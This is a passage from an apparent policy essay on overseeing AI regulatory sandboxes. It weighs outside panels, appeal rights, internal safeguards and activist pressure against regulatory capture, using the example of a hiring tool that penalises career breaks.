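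The exit report could become a success story for both the authority and the start-up, because the authority writes it about a project it selected and supervised, and the draft doesn't require the report to record disagreement. The panel would add a statement of up to two pages, which the authority would publish even if the start-up blocked the report. The authority could remove trade secrets from the statement but not criticism.

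After the project, the officials' view of career breaks may become advice to the whole industry. Before reusing that view, the authority would publish it as a proposed interpretation and give everyone, including carers, former prisoners and rival developers, two months to comment. It would also check the tool a year after launch, because the start-up may have retrained it. Under the draft, follow-up after a project is voluntary and serves mainly to judge whether the sandbox worked and to encourage the use of AI, but the authorities that police products on the market can also ask for the sandbox's information.

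The prices below are rough guesses for a six-month project.

| Stage | Delay for the start-up | Public money | Secrets that outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | None, if the panel comments within the three months allowed | Two days of the panel's time per application | None |
| Test plan | Two weeks | Ten days of the statistician's time, plus the extra test | Test design and detailed results, for two people |
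| Incidents | Up to a week for each request to suspend | A few days of the two readers' time | Incident record, for the same two people |
| Exit report | None, if the panel writes its statement in the two months allowed for the report | Two days of the panel's time | Nothing new |
| Later guidance | None | Several weeks of officials' time | None |

Only two stages of the sandbox expose a firm's secrets. In the invented example, two readers cost the start-up 2, but any number of groups could comment on selection and guidance without adding to its risk. An authority that wants wide participation should therefore seek most of it before projects start and after they end.

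The recommendation from the member states also asks them to keep administrative burdens low for both authorities and innovators. Two weeks is a burden for a firm of thirty people. The authority could reduce it by treating the panel's silence as consent after a deadline.

### Advice or a right to appeal

The panel described above can ask questions, add a test and publish its disagreement, but it can't overturn decisions. This light version works if the officials are uninformed, because they will probably act on a good objection. If they have come round to the start-up's view, they can respond to every objection without changing anything.

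A stronger version would let the panel appeal to a court, or to a second body such as a small tribunal. The cost to firms depends mostly on how quickly appeals are decided. In the invented example, an honest start-up still gains 7 from joining after accounting for the two readers and the cost of answering questions. Suppose each month's delay costs it 4, and the panel appeals in one project out of ten. If a court takes a year, the expected cost is 4.8 and the gain falls to 2.2. If a tribunal decides within a month, the expected cost is 0.4 and the gain is 6.6. If the panel appealed in one project out of five, the expected cost of using the court would be 9.6, and the start-up would do better to stay away.

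These sums assume that the start-up can't sell the tool until the appeal ends. Letting it sell in the meantime would remove most of the cost, but employers using it might reject thousands of women before the judges ruled.

The panel should be able to appeal against the officials' interpretation of the law, so that an appeal has a purpose even though the start-up is protected from fines. If the tribunal rejected the officials' advice, the start-up would pay no fine for the past, but it would have to remove the penalty.

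A right to delay a product is also worth money, so somebody will be tempted to misuse it. A developer could hold up a competitor's launch, or a union could offer to drop its appeal in return for recognition at the start-up. It would be safer to give the right only to the panel as a whole, and only on points it had raised in writing during the project.

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues for a much stronger role, with regulators giving the people AI affects a share of decision-making authority. But it is about AI regulation in general, and firms can't opt out of most regulation. In a voluntary sandbox, a panel with a vote on every decision would probably drive away the firms with the most to hide and some honest ones too.

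A reasonable compromise is to use the light version for each project and allow appeals only against interpretations that the authority plans to apply to other firms, because mistakes in those do the most harm. An appeal would concern future guidance and not the launch of the start-up's tool, so the start-up wouldn't have to wait.

### Safeguards with no outsider in the room

Some ways of preventing capture don't increase the risk of leaks. Moss and Carpenter review a range of them in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the concluding chapter of their book on capture. They suspect that capture is weak or absent in most agencies, which suggests that some ordinary safeguards already work. They also stress that the remedy has to fit the cause.

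Published exit reports are the simplest option. Norway's data protection authority published final reports on its completed sandbox projects, and the canton of Zurich publishes reports with recommendations and short explanatory videos. The Datasphere Initiative praises both, and firms still applied to the sandboxes. However, firms might be less keen to join if the report could include a finding that their product was unfair. Reports are also published too late to change the tests, so outsiders would learn about the career-break penalty only if somebody had measured it.

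The authority would lose its staff's knowledge of the tool if it rotated them, but it could keep its team and still hear a different view. Moss and Carpenter cite James Kwak's proposal for independent "devil's advocates" inside agencies. Such an official could spend a week arguing that the penalty for career breaks is unlawful. This is cheap and brings in nobody from outside, but a colleague who wants a promotion may not argue very hard.

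Dividing a task between regulators can also help prevent capture. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that separate regulators each know less, so a firm finds it harder to collude with them. But Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, found that in complex industries even well-meaning regulators may depend on firms for expertise they lack. Splitting a small AI team in two could increase that dependence. For the hiring tool, bringing in an equality body that already has its own lawyers would be better.

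An inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside government, could check whether officials had accepted gifts or were discussing jobs with the start-up. An inspector who covers many agencies is also hard to capture. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz make the same argument about the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, which deals with every industry. But finding no gifts or job offers would not show whether the penalty for career breaks is fair.

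A public advocate inside government would examine the substance. Its staff would be civil servants with a legal duty of secrecy, so the start-up would probably fear them less than it would fear a charity. If each had a 0.1% risk of leaking, ten of them would cost the start-up only 1. US consumer advocates have probably lowered utilities' returns, but they had public hearings and could appeal. Moss and Carpenter report Schwarcz's finding that consumer programmes work best when the representatives share a clear purpose and combine expertise with legitimacy. Civil servants can acquire the expertise, but few women with career breaks would see them as their representatives.

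Courts are independent of the sandbox and can reject decisions that lack good reasons or evidence. Elizabeth Magill recommends more court review in her chapter of the same book, but she concedes that it comes only after the decision and needs somebody with standing to sue. In the hiring project, that person would also have to know what the officials had decided. A court might also refuse to hear a case about informal advice.

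### Campaigners who stay outside

Groups can also put pressure on officials by campaigning against the company. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013) analyzes when this helps the public. Its example is an oil company with a disused platform. Dismantling the platform would cost the company *c* and bring the rest of society a benefit *v*, so it is worth doing when *v* is greater than *c*. The company won't do it voluntarily, because it gains nothing.

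The regulator knows *v* but gives too much weight to the company's profits, 1 + *α* instead of 1. It therefore orders the company to dismantle the platform only if *v* is at least (1 + *α*)*c*. If *c* is 10 and *α* is 0.5, the threshold is 15, so a platform stays in place when dismantling it would bring a benefit of 12, even though that exceeds the cost.

Activists know less than the regulator because they have only a rough estimate of *v*. If that estimate is high enough, they start a boycott, and nobody can pay them to stop. The company gives in once the boycott threatens to cost it as much as dismantling would. Campaigning also wastes time and money, at a rate of *γ* per unit of that threat in the model.

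The regulator moves first and has to anticipate the boycott. Let *P* be the probability that activists will act if the regulator doesn't. Ordering the company to dismantle the platform is worth *v* − (1 + *α*)*c* to the regulator, and waiting is worth *P* × (*v* − (1 + *α* + *γ*)*c*). With *γ* at 0.2 and *P* at 0.5, these are *v* − 15 and 0.5 × (*v* − 17), which are equal when *v* is 13. The threshold for giving the order therefore falls from 15 to 13. The regulator is as biased as before, but it would rather give the order than risk a boycott that would cost the company the same and also waste effort.

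Too much pressure can do harm. If *P* rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to 7, and the regulator orders companies to spend 10 for a benefit of 7. (The numbers are invented, and the example holds *P* fixed, whereas in the model it rises with *v*.) The activists therefore do the most good when they are well informed, campaign cheaply and have a standard close to the true cost.

The Brent Spar dispute of 1995 went badly by this measure. The UK government had approved Shell's plan to sink the platform, relying on Shell's estimate that it contained 50 tonnes of oil. Greenpeace estimated 5,500 tonnes and called a boycott, and Shell dropped the plan. Later audits found 75 to 100 tonnes, so the activists had forced Shell into a worse choice for society.

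Daubanes and Rochet also show that activists put less pressure on the regulator if they draw conclusions from its silence. When it gives no order, they lower their estimate of *v* and are less likely to act. The model would also fail if the industry could manipulate the activists. *The Rise of NGO Activism* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2019), a later version, considers a harmful project that a regulator approves under industry influence. It offers corporate lobbying as one explanation for the growth of campaigning organisations, and the additional information they got from the internet as another. Both versions are theoretical and don't measure how often campaigns correct a captured regulator.

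For the hiring tool, *c* would be the cost of removing the penalty for career breaks and *v* the benefit to applicants. Job applicants don't buy the tool, so they can't boycott the start-up, but a union could name the employers that use it. But campaigners would know far less than the officials, and sandbox secrecy makes an error like Greenpeace's more likely. Tests of the tool after it goes on sale and the panel's published statement would help campaigners choose the right target.

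Unlike any seat in the sandbox, the threat of a campaign also gives the start-up no reason to stay away, because the start-up faces that threat whether or not it joins. The threat may even encourage it to join, because working with the authority would give it something to say to its critics. But a group that has promised to keep the start-up's secrets can't campaign on what it has learned. If a union and a women's organisation are both able to follow the project, one of them should probably refuse the confidential file.
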